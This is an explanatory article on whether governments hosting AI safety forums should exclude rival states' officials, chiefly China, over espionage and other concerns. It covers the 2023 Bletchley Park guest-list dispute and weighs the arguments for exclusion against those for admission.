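# Whether to exclude rival states' officials from AI safety forums over espionage concerns

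## The forums, the options and the dispute over China at Bletchley Park

An AI safety forum is a one-off or recurring meeting where governments discuss the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Host governments have to decide whether to invite officials from states they accuse of spying on them. Some people want to exclude these officials because a safety meeting puts them close to people and knowledge that their governments may want. Others want to include them because a rival's AI systems can do damage abroad whether or not its officials attend. Hosts have often chosen a compromise between the two positions.

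In this debate, a rival state is one that the host or other members of a forum regard as a security threat, a view that is often mutual. Nearly all the AI cases so far concern China, which has its own security fears about the West, but the question of exclusion would also arise for Russian officials, or for American officials at a meeting in Beijing. It first became a public dispute in 2023, when Britain invited China to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the country's former Second World War codebreaking centre north of London.

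### Where the question comes up

Leaders' summits get the most attention. Heads of government and ministers attend, along with company executives and a smaller number of academics and campaigners. Britain held the first in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India have hosted later ones. Most of what delegates discuss is not very sensitive, since much of it is meant for a public statement and what they keep private tends to be political bargaining.

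Technical networks differ from summits in that their members are AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that study and test advanced AI, and the people who attend are often the ones who run the tests. These tests, called evaluations, measure what a model can do or how it behaves, often in dangerous areas such as cyberattacks. Institutes from a group of countries that did not include China launched the International Network in San Francisco in November 2024. Tsinghua CISS's *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* (2024), a preview of that meeting from a security-studies centre in Beijing, put risk assessment and safety testing of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) at the top of the agenda. Unlike a summit communiqué, detailed test methods and unpublished results can be sensitive, since they may show where a model is dangerous or how to get round its safeguards.

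In bilateral talks, such as those the United States and China held in Geneva in May 2024, diplomats and specialists from two governments meet alone. Excluding the rival would mean not holding the talks, so the choice is whether to talk and with whom. The two sides can share anything from prepared positions to a warning about a particular incident, but each controls what it discloses.

United Nations processes are at the open end of the range. Every member state may take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly set up in 2025, and no single government can exclude another. Because so many delegations are present, participants should not bring secret information.

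The last type of forum is the unofficial dialogue, often called Track II, among scientists, other experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments. They mostly discuss published research and their own opinions, though some of them know much more than they have published. One such dialogue took place at Ditchley Park in Oxfordshire from 18 to 20 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), more than 20 scientists and governance experts from China, the United States, Canada, Britain and other European countries attended, and some of them signed a joint call for coordinated action on AI safety. The meeting caused nothing like the argument over the summit.

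The loudest dispute between governments over a guest list was about a summit, even though the technical networks are more sensitive.

### What a host can choose

A host has more choices than yes or no. From the most open to the most closed, they run roughly as follows.

- Full admission. The rival's officials attend every session, receive every paper and may sign whatever the meeting agrees.

- Limits on sessions. The host opens some meetings to the rival and holds others without it. At the Seoul summit of May 2024, China was on the general participants list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), but it was not among the governments that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs named as attending the online leaders' session.

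- Limits on delegates. The host can ask for diplomats and not engineers, cap the size of a delegation, or refuse a visa to a particular person.

- Limits on documents. A government can sit in the room without receiving the technical papers. The reverse also happens: Australia, which is nobody's idea of a rival in this company, took part in the Seoul leaders' session only by joining its outcome document.

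- Limits on membership. A standing body can create classes such as core member, associate and observer, with different rights to vote, attend and read. This is tiered membership.

- No invitation. The host need not refuse anybody in public. It can define the meeting so that the rival falls outside it, as a gathering of the G7 (a group of seven large, rich democracies) does to China automatically. In a standing body, members can also remove a state that already has a seat, which is a good deal harder to do quietly.

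Exclusion here means leaving a state's officials out altogether or removing them. Limits on sessions, delegates, documents or membership are forms of partial admission, and hosts can combine them.

These choices concern officials, meaning people who attend on behalf of a government. Barring all nationals of a country is a far wider measure, though people on both sides of the argument sometimes confuse the two. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the confirmed attendees, with China among the governments. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, are listed under academia and civil society, and the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent are listed with the other firms. Britain could have withdrawn its invitation to the Chinese government and still hosted all four of these organisations.

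The line between officials and other participants is not always clear. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state institution, so its researchers are on a public payroll even when they speak for no ministry. A bar on all Chinese nationals would also exclude people whom a bar on officials would not, such as a Chinese citizen who works for a British university or an American AI company. Many of the people it turned away would have no connection with the Chinese government beyond their passport. A bar on officials, however, would keep out a vice minister but not an engineer from a company. A host worried about espionage therefore has to say how it thinks the spying would happen.

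### The guest list, June to October 2023

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the summit in June 2023 during a visit to Washington. The UK government's announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, promised a meeting of "key countries", which left open whether China would be included. On the same trip, Downing Street used a narrower phrase, calling the summit an opportunity for "like-minded countries" to come together, according to City A.M.'s *Sunak in DC*. Asked whether this was an alliance against China and Russia on AI, Sunak's spokesman said it was not.

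By August, the British government was debating internally whether to invite China, according to an anonymous source cited in *Will the AI Summit in the UK this Fall Take Place?* in the Asia Business Daily. Allies were likely to oppose sharing information about AI with Beijing, but leaving China out was hard because Britain wanted a multilateral summit. No date had been announced, and the article treated China's attendance as one of the factors that could decide whether the summit took place.

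Japan reportedly told Britain that it would not support inviting China. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, relayed this from a report by the Japanese business daily Nikkei. The Japanese government thought it too early to bring China into top-level discussions before the G7 had reached some consensus, and the report mentioned alternatives, including a separate summit for G7 leaders. Global Times has an obvious interest in a story about a divided G7, but it credited the substance to Nikkei's Japanese and British government sources. The reported objection was about the order of negotiations, not spying. A Chinese analyst quoted by Global Times pointed out that China's attendance would let Britain and others learn more about China's progress in AI.

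Over the weekend of 9 and 10 September, British police confirmed that they had arrested a suspected spy, a man in his twenties who lived in Edinburgh. The Sunday Times reported that he worked as a researcher in the British parliament. According to Hong Kong Free Press (2023), the arrest dated from March, when officers also detained a second, older man, in his thirties. They suspected both of breaking the Official Secrets Act and had bailed them until October. Sunak raised the matter with Li Qiang, China's premier, at the G20 summit in New Delhi, and spoke of "very strong concerns" over Chinese interference in democracy. Beijing called the affair a "political farce".

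The researcher denied the allegation and said he was "completely innocent", Heren (2023) reported for the radio station LBC in *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row*. Prosecutors charged both men in April 2024 but dropped the case in September 2025, shortly before the trial was due to begin, saying the evidence no longer met the standard for the offence.

In the same fortnight as the news of the arrest, the Guardian reported that Sunak was considering a compromise that would admit Chinese officials to only one of the summit's two days. Global Times tied the report to what it called London's "China spies" farce and quoted Chinese experts who accused the British government of bowing to the hawks in parliament. The Guardian's own sources, however, cited concern about espionage but said the plan was not a direct result of the researcher's arrest.

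The dates give that distinction some support. Downing Street was already talking about like-minded countries in June, and Tokyo had reportedly objected to inviting China by August, before the public knew of any arrest. But the police had made the arrests in March, so ministers may have known about them, and nobody outside government can rule out that this affected their thinking. The news in September clearly made an invitation politically harder, because Conservative MPs who already wanted the government to classify China formally as a threat could now point to a suspected spy in their own building.

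On 19 September the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed that Britain had invited China anyway, arguing that it could not protect the public from AI's risks while excluding a leading AI power. HuffPost UK predicted a furious backlash from Conservative MPs. It also noted that Sunak had taken a position between his critics and Beijing by calling China an "epoch-defining challenge" but not a "threat".

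The backlash included a letter from Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, urging him to reconsider. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023), a comment from the London foreign-policy institute published two days before the summit, counted China's participation among its most controversial aspects. Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, answered Truss in City A.M.'s *UK minister*. He said the summit would deal with safety and "absolutely not" with innovations in AI, which Britain would want to share only with allies. His assurance depends on keeping the two subjects separate, and people who work on AI dispute how far one can discuss making a system safe without discussing how to build it.

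Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, confirmed on 26 October that China had accepted the invitation, but said he would wait to see who turned up (LBC, *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden*, 2023). The National (2023) reported that Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, was expected to attend with representatives of the foreign ministry, companies and academia.

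### 1 and 2 November 2023

Nobody disputes that Wu attended the first day and spoke at the opening plenary, where he shared a stage with the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, described the scene in Time as apparent harmony over growing tension, because Washington had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China two weeks earlier. Also on the first day, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on identifying and reducing AI risks.

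The rest of the first day consisted mainly of eight roundtables, according to the programme in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Four dealt with risks: misuse of frontier AI (including for biological and cyber attacks), unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of human control, and damage to society such as the disruption of elections. The other four covered what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. A conversation about biological misuse could in principle reveal sensitive information. But the organisers planned to publish conclusions from every session, and the delegates came from dozens of governments, companies and universities, so few people would choose to disclose a secret there.

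Accounts conflict on whether China took part in the second day. The Jordan Times wrote that Britain had invited China to the first day but not to the "more sensitive discussions" on the second, which took place largely behind closed doors. CGTN (2023), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that Wu led a delegation at the summit on both days.

Both can be right, because there was more than one meeting on 2 November. More than two weeks earlier, the UK government had said in its programme that Sunak would convene "a small group of governments, companies and experts" while Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, reconvened her international counterparts. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo’s Participation* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also described a summit at two levels, one for heads of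 government and one for ministers, and placed the ministry's vice-minister in the second.

As far as public accounts show, China was not in Sunak's group. The National (2023) listed those due at his opening session, on international priorities for the next five years: the United States, the European Union, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the UN in person, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore by video. A further session added the leading AI companies. The day produced an agreement on testing, which the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) attributed to ten countries, the European Union and ten companies. Neither China nor any Chinese company was among them.

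The testing agreement was the part of Bletchley closest to the work that worries security officials. The governments planned to test the next generation of models together for risks, including those to national security, and to explore staff exchanges and secondments. They would also share results with other countries where a model would be used, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". Sunak, in the text of his speech from the UK government (2023), credited the agreement to "like-minded governments and AI companies", echoing the phrase from June.

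Wu's ministry, however, said that he also attended a "ministerial meeting" on the second day, Thursday, according to *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*, a Reuters report of 3 November that The Japan Times (2023) also carried. Britain had not listed him among the participants in Sunak's session, and he was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph. He was most likely at the parallel meeting of ministers, which fits the claim in the article much better than the leaders' meeting in the headline.

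Only the Chinese side has claimed that Wu sat with the ministers. A British spokesperson declined to comment on the participation of individual countries, and the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) list the topics of the second day's roundtables but not which governments attended each. The British government could easily have denied the Chinese account, but did not. If Wu did attend, the published summaries suggest that he heard about deepfakes in elections, a planned scientific report on AI risks, and the uses of AI in public services and medicine, which would have been of little interest to an intelligence officer.

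China therefore attended the whole first day and probably the ministerial part of the second, but it did not get a seat with Sunak or a place in the testing agreement. This was more than the one day out of two that the Guardian had reported, but much less than full admission.

Why Britain drew the line there is less certain. Dowden came closest to explaining it when he told Bloomberg TV, in remarks that Reuters repeated, that like-minded countries would work together in some sessions and that it "might not be appropriate for China to join". Reuters added that Britain may have wanted a united front behind an agreement that China did not support, or that protocol may have mattered because Wu was junior to the others on the second day. The Chinese ministry would not say why it had not agreed to the testing proposal, and it is unclear whether Britain ever asked it to agree.

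The official lists also make the split look less like a measure aimed at China alone. Of the 27 governments that Britain had confirmed as guests, 18 are not named in the testing statement. Ireland, Spain and the Netherlands were at least represented through the European Union. But India, Brazil, Israel and Switzerland are missing too, as is New Zealand, which shares intelligence with Britain and the United States as a member of the Five Eyes alliance. Still, a host can keep a meeting small in order to exclude one guest, and Dowden's remark shows that China's absence was at least partly deliberate. The claim that fear of spying was behind it rests on the Guardian's unnamed sources, who spoke some weeks before the summit.

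## The case for keeping rival officials out

The Conservatives who wanted China off the Bletchley guest list said little about spying at the summit itself. Liz Truss published her letter to Sunak on 26 October 2023, a week before the delegates arrived. She wrote that she was "deeply disturbed" that Britain would welcome officials from a state that had used technology to oppress millions of people, and that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". In the passages quoted in City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*, she did not suggest that the delegates would steal anything.

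Fear of espionage is one of six arguments for exclusion, and some could hold even if others fail. Four of the others are that members will not speak freely in front of a rival, that the rival will not keep its agreements, that it will steer or obstruct the forum, and that an invitation confers legitimacy. The sixth is that willing states should agree on rules first and let the others in afterwards.

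Even a correct argument about the rival does not justify excluding its officials if partial admission or ordinary precautions would deal with the problem.

### Spying

Supporters of exclusion assume that intelligence services use whatever access they get. A delegation gets into the building, hears informal conversations and learns who runs the tests. Chatham House recalled that the heads of the British and American security services had appeared together in 2022 to warn about China, which the FBI's director called the biggest long-term threat to their countries' economic and national security. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* reported that by September 2026 American officials had found evidence that entities linked to China were trying to steal or replicate the most advanced American models. Supporters therefore see little sense in tightening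 security at the laboratories and then inviting the Chinese government to meet the people who work with them.

Truss cited as a precedent the 2020 decision by Oliver Dowden, then digital secretary, to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G networks. She thought the same concerns should have ruled out inviting China to Bletchley. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Huawei's equipment would have carried other people's traffic for years, whereas a delegate stays for two days and hears only what the host allows. Dowden apparently saw no contradiction between removing Huawei and inviting China, since he announced that China had accepted.

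The risk of spying justifies excluding a rival's officials only if the meeting gives them access to something sensitive, they can get it there more easily than hackers or recruited insiders could get it elsewhere, and ordinary precautions fail. These conditions are more plausible for a working group of testers than for a leaders' summit, though only evidence can show how often delegates have actually spied at such meetings.

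The most direct reply to the espionage concern is that the host also learns about its rivals. Former American officials argued in July 2026 that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, South China Morning Post). Bob Seeley, a Conservative MP who had pushed for a tougher line on Beijing, accepted that China might "see what everyone is up to" at Bletchley and then go its own way, but still called the invitation "broadly good news" (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*). This reply is weaker for a country that is ahead in AI, because it has more to give away than to learn.

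### Candour

The second argument is that rival officials can hamper discussion even if they steal nothing. *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, by Garfinkel and Heim, reports on a workshop that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, held before the Bletchley summit. Several participants wanted China to attend the summit. The arguments against inviting it were that some important topics would "not be as freely explored" with Chinese representatives in the room, that there would be more discord, and that other states might be less keen to come.

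If a government's testers found that a model from one of its own companies gives useful help with making a pathogen, the government might tell its allies. It would be unlikely to do so in front of a rival that could exploit the finding or enjoy the embarrassment. Officials may also avoid criticising an ally's policy while the rival is present. Vetting the rival's delegates does not solve this problem, because the other participants would still hold back.

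The case for excluding rival officials depends on how much more candidly the other participants would speak without them. Excluding them from the first day of the Bletchley summit would have made little difference, because so many people were in the room. Exclusion makes much more sense for a small network of institutes comparing unpublished test results, since its members benefit mainly from speaking frankly to each other.

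Garfinkel and Heim's own reply is that they thought side meetings among smaller groups would partly solve the problem. Hosts do hold such meetings. In September 2026 the White House was considering one with AI executives on the sidelines of Xi Jinping's state visit, and an official told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese would not be invited. The danger is that all the serious conversations move to the side meeting, leaving the rival invited only to a ceremony. Garfinkel and Heim also suggested that the host ask other states about their enthusiasm.

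### Bad faith

Truss said that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit, given its attitude to international law. In an essay published before Bletchley, Air Street Press, the publication of a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies, argued that China was still violating market-opening commitments it had made to join the World Trade Organization in 2001, and that its AI regulations served political control more than safety. The essay also cited China's record of hiding disasters, including a four-month cover-up of the 2002 SARS outbreak.

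The record on disasters is probably the most relevant to AI safety. Governments depend on each other for early warning of dangerous incidents, and a government that conceals accidents from its own citizens is unlikely to report them to foreigners.

In September 2026, a week before Xi's visit, top American officials doubted that any agreement with China on AI could be credibly enforced or verified, according to the Los Angeles Times, which did not name them. Satellite photographs can reveal a missile silo, but not that a company skipped a safety test. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, accepted that the Communist Party would dislike an AI it could not control, but he thought it "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing would therefore want a negotiated solution, particularly while it believed it was behind.

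Washington went ahead with talks anyway. Days later the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios). They also planned a channel for warning each other of dangerous incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought these limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, but he saw some value in dialogue for understanding the risks and building confidence.

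A government can consistently distrust a rival and still hold talks with it. Doubts about the rival's promises are a good reason not to rely on them, which is different from refusing to meet its officials. Bad faith justifies exclusion when members would make a concession in return for the rival's promise, such as delaying a model or disclosing a test method, and would have no way to detect cheating. The Bletchley Declaration did not require any such concession.

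Sunak's answer to his critics therefore missed Truss's point. In his closing speech he said that some people had opposed inviting China, that others had thought an agreement with it impossible, and that "both were wrong" (UK Government). China's signature showed that an agreement was possible. But Truss had predicted that China would not comply, and the statement contained so few duties that China's conduct could hardly prove her right or wrong.

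Distrust makes inspection more important, and nobody can negotiate inspections with a state that is absent. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a campaign group, told the Los Angeles Times that Washington should push for a verifiable international regime with mutual monitoring. Recent diplomacy has fallen far short of that. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. But according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement included the agreement. Without a text, neither side can easily show that the other has broken the agreement.

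### Obstruction

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, is the critics' main example of how China uses a seat in an international body. The Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative think tank in Washington, described a long effort by China to place its citizens in influential posts and subsidise its companies' participation in technical meetings. Houlin Zhao, a Chinese national, was then finishing his second term as the agency's secretary-general. China is known for sending the largest delegation to the ITU's study groups, where much of the drafting happens, according to *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law*.

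Air Street Press made more serious allegations, claiming that China had forced company delegates to take their phones into the voting booth to prove that they had voted "correctly", and had told others to hold up a group's work until it accepted Chinese proposals. China also used Huawei to promote "New IP", a redesign of the internet's basic protocol. According to Air Street, it would let network operators see the content of a message, identify its sender and recipient, and block it. DFRLab's *China’s bid to rewrite the internet’s DNA* (2025), which opposed the proposal, conceded that it had not passed but warned that it remained in the ITU's study groups.

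Critics have similar complaints about other parts of the UN. ISHR, a human-rights organisation in Geneva, accused China of leading efforts to obstruct independent campaign groups at the UN (ISHR, 2025). In AI forums, critics fear endless delay over wording and a text in which "safety" includes controlling what people may say.

The fullest reply is Sheehan and Feldgoise's *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (2023). They read submissions from 15 American private-sector organisations, most of them industry associations, to a US government inquiry into Chinese participation in standards bodies. Only one described an instance of undue influence, and two more asserted that the concern existed. Conversations with American standards professionals suggested the same. They tentatively concluded that manipulation was rare and mostly failed, but noted that some organisations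 might have kept quiet for fear of a backlash in China or an overreaction in Washington. They accepted that manipulation happens, and cited a 2021 Wall Street Journal report of two telecoms meetings at which Chinese participants were told to vote for Huawei's proposal.

The size of China's presence is also poor evidence of its power. ITIF's *Unpacking the Biden Administration’s Strategy for Technical Standards* (2023), from another Washington think tank, criticised American officials for treating a growing number of Chinese submissions as growing influence. Sheehan and Feldgoise add that China subsidises its firms for each proposal, which produces many weak ones that committees quickly reject.

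Sheehan and Feldgoise found most standards bodies robust because industry leads them, decisions need consensus and nobody has to adopt the result. Their exception was the ITU's standards arm, where governments are the members and geopolitics drives decisions. AI safety forums are also made up of governments, so the overall finding is less reassuring for them. But their statements are mostly voluntary so far, and a country can ignore a text it dislikes.

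How much harm a rival can do depends on the powers that come with its seat. A summit host sets the agenda and can publish its own summary even if a guest objects. Exclusion is much easier to defend in a standing body that decides by consensus, because one member can block everything, although the founders could also choose a different voting rule. Air Street itself acknowledged that democracies had rallied to defeat many of China's efforts at the ITU, which they could do because they were members too. The White House's 2025 *America's AI Action Plan* takes a similar position. Under a heading on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, it calls for the United States to argue "vigorously" for its own approach inside them, in a passage quoted by Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*.

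### Legitimacy

Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader whom Beijing has sanctioned, made this argument most forcefully. He said in Channel 4 News' *‘I don’t believe [China] should be at the AI summit’* (2023) on 11 September, just after the news of the arrests, that he opposed China's attendance. He told the Daily Mail that China was not part of the "free world" and that "engaging with them only makes us look weak", remarks that HuffPost UK repeated. He later said the government's stance smelled of appeasement.

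He told PoliticsHome he had no "problem" with engagement so long as Britain engaged "from a position of strength", by which he meant warning Beijing to stop its hostile activity and acting to block it. He objected to offering a seat without asking for anything in return.

Truss's argument was more moral than tactical. She argued that a state that uses AI to repress its own people gains undeserved respectability from a place among the governments making AI safe. That principle would apply to many states that are not rivals. Saudi Arabia also signed the Bletchley Declaration, and its human-rights record did not cause a comparable row over its invitation.

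Precautions help least against the concern that an invitation gives a rival government recognition, because the harm comes from the invitation itself. Keeping its officials out of the group photograph would not take back the recognition. The argument holds only if that recognition is worth something to the rival. China has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, and Rishi Sunak had met its premier at the G20 less than two months before the Bletchley summit, so one more conference could not have added much. An invitation would be worth more to a government that others were trying to isolate, such as Russia's after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

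The usual reply is that a seat reflects capability and is not a reward for good conduct. Zhang (2023) answered Duncan Smith in the state-run China Daily article *AI summit not a tool to dictate high-tech rules*, citing a Stanford report that nine of the ten institutions publishing the most AI papers were in China. Cleverly defended the invitation on much the same ground. The United States also negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union for decades without endorsing communism.

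### Starting small

The last argument applies if the rival wants less cooperation than the other states, even if it neither spies nor cheats. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, observed that many international organisations begin with far fewer members than their designers eventually hope to include. In their rational-choice explanation, each state acts on its own preferences. The most committed states agree on demanding rules among themselves, then admit others on those terms.

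In a hypothetical example, five states each run ten safety tests a year and must decide how many results every member has to share. State A wants nine, B eight, C five, and D and E three. Each prefers the outcome closest to its own number, and staying outside counts as zero.

If all five meet at the start and vote by majority, they set the rule at five, the middle preference. Suppose instead that A and B begin alone and set the rule at eight. C would rather have five, but it joins because eight is closer to five than zero is. D and E stay out because zero is closer to what they want. Some years later an accident frightens D, which now wants five and joins for the same reason as C.

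| | Members | Results each must share | Total shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five from the start | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| A and B start, C joins | 3 | 8 | 24 |
| D joins later | 4 | 8 | 32 |

The club shares slightly less than the open forum at first, and overtakes it only when D changes its mind. If E also comes to favor five and joins, then C, D and E have three of the five votes and can cut the rule from eight to five. To keep the benefit of starting small, the founders have to require more than a simple majority for changes.

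Air Street Press reached a similar conclusion without using the model. It argued that inviting "a motivated adversary with a clear philosophy" was reckless because democracies had not yet agreed among themselves what AI governance was for. Japan reportedly wanted a G7 consensus before talks with China, which follows the same logic.

The argument justifies excluding a rival only temporarily, and only if it has a real way to join later. The club must also offer something outsiders want, and the rival must differ from the members in how much cooperation it wants. If it wants a different kind of cooperation, as Air Street believed of China, it may never join on the founders' terms. Garfinkel and Heim, by contrast, thought China would be more likely to adopt rules it had helped to write.

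AI also differs from the example because a country that builds a dangerous model can harm members and non-members alike, whereas a state outside the club in the example merely shares nothing. That harm could occur while members wait for the country to change its mind.

In September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union signed a call for control of frontier AI models, according to *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, a comment piece in the Indian newspaper The Tribune. They wanted mandatory testing with outside review, common standards, and shared reports of serious incidents. The group, which included Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, was roughly a club of willing states, but the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, did not sign.

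## The case for admitting them

The United States and China, whose governments were missing from that call, have most of the computing power that frontier AI needs. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to a report by the UN's scientific panel on AI cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

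Supporters of admission argue that AI risks cross borders, that China is more likely to follow rules it helped to write, that the host country learns about the visiting one, and that governments in regular contact are less likely to misread each other in a crisis. These are reasons to talk to a rival, but they don't by themselves show that its officials need to attend a particular forum.

### Risks that cross borders

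On 26 October 2023, the day Truss published her letter, Sunak defended China's invitation to Bletchley. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that AI "does not respect borders" and that no strategy for it could be serious without "at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers. He had just warned of dangers ranging from chemical and biological weapons to, in the most unlikely cases, a complete loss of human control. Cleverly had already linked the invitation to the British public's safety in his September statement, carried in VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*.

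In *Without China onside, Sunak’s global AI safety summit will be pointless*, a comment piece for City A.M., Petropoulos argued that everyone is only as safe as the world's least cautious developer allows, because people can copy a dangerous model cheaply and misuse it from anywhere. He did not expect American restrictions on chip sales to solve the problem. Developers were getting about 2.5 times more out of the same chips each year, so a training job that took 1,000 chips would need only 64 three years later (1,000 ÷ 2.5³). American companies benefit from the same gains, so China won't necessarily catch up, but reaching any fixed level of danger takes fewer chips each year.

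It is hard to dispute that one country's AI models can endanger people in others. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, May 2026) cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did. Anyone who used that help could harm people far from China.

Rules that omit China still protect people from the models they cover, so calling them "pointless" goes too far. China's attendance also improves safety only if its developers behave differently afterwards. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, expects the most important decisions to happen inside the two countries, each acting out of self-interest. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which the two governments share some information about threats and testing practices,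 but neither makes its own precautions depend on the other's. Some of that sharing doesn't require a meeting, since Chinese developers can read published test methods.

Berry, the minister for AI, told City A.M. that the world could not have one Chinese way of ensuring safety and another for everyone else, because "that would not be safe". Two methods can be safe, and one may catch what the other misses. The danger is that one is much weaker, or that nobody can compare their results. Resolving either problem would take a meeting of testers rather than a leaders' summit.

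The argument also depends on whether the rival has advanced AI developers. It is strong for China, but gives little reason to admit a hostile state that has none.

### Rules it helped to write

Several participants in the workshop that Garfinkel and Heim described thought China would be more likely to adopt a global framework if it could legitimately see itself as a co-creator. That would be difficult if the founders had left China out at the start.

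They also thought Bletchley might be a "unique and fleeting opportunity". China had not yet settled its rules for advanced AI, so outsiders could still influence them, but it might lose this "plasticity" quickly as it made policy by itself. Few other meetings offered the chance, because the G7, the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) and anything Washington organised would probably exclude China, while the UN would include it but might struggle to make progress.

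Their evidence that China was open to influence was modest. Prominent Chinese academics had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and Chinese representatives had signalled interest in global governance. Fynn Heide, a researcher on Chinese AI policy and the only participant the report names, argued that the summit could influence China for the better.

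One participant disagreed that Britain should invite China, because China's presence could make the summit less productive. This objection and the co-creator argument can both be right. China may follow rules more faithfully if it helped write them, but its involvement may also make them weaker. Hosts have to choose between a modest text that China might follow and a demanding one that it would probably ignore. People who want to start with a small club prefer the demanding text and hope that China joins later.

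The co-creator argument applies only if the rival state helps draft the text, though, not if its delegation just arrives to sign a finished one. A host that admits a rival to the opening session but keeps it out of the drafting accepts most of the political drawbacks of the invitation and gets little of this benefit.

### Whether the opening closed

Three years later, China's policy still looks open to influence. *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) found that concern about catastrophic risks had grown among China's leaders after Bletchley. The Communist Party's main policy decision of 2024 called for a regulatory body for AI safety, and Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for measures to prevent a loss of human control. In 2025 a national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *A U.S.-China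 Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Karson and Koh), a preview of research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank.

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) considered May 2026 a much better time for talks than 2024. Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, called the results similar to his company's. The lab's head, Zhou Bowen, was also leading a new working group on safety standards, according to a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*.

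China has written many rules in the meantime, as the workshop expected. Sheehan calls its AI regulations the most extensive and detailed in the world, but he also says that regulators keep revising the system and that China's policy community readily adapts American ideas. China is therefore still open to ideas from other countries' rules.

There were other chances besides Bletchley. The UN's Global Dialogue brought all 193 member states together in July 2026, though some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised found it abstract. Washington agreed in 2026 to regular talks with Beijing on AI, although the workshop's participants had expected it to keep China out of its meetings. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that China's account of the Shenzhen summit in November promised more cooperation on AI, days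 after new American chip restrictions.

Britain invited China in 2023, so the record does not show that it could safely have left China out, and the workshop's warning about doing so was never tested. Singer noted in 2024 that Chinese leaders had repeatedly praised Bletchley's role. The invitation may have helped to keep them interested, though nobody can tell how much.

Opportunities for talks with China seem to recur rather than close for good as its rules mature. Official talks between Washington and Beijing stopped for two years after Geneva and resumed when both governments had a new reason to worry. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) dates the turning point to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release the model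 publicly. If alarm drives interest in talks, there will probably be more opportunities, though a host cannot choose when they arise.

The case for any particular invitation is getting weaker even as the case for contact gets stronger. In 2023, a British summit was one of very few places where governments could discuss the risks of AI with China. A host in late 2026 can exclude China knowing that it will meet the same officials elsewhere.

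### What a host learns

Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued for talking on grounds of American self-interest. At the Asia Society event in July 2026 that Chow reported on, she asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them.

This is the espionage argument with the roles reversed. If American officials can discover Chinese weaknesses by attending talks, Chinese officials can discover American ones. A security official in Beijing could also quote Chu to argue that China should stay away.

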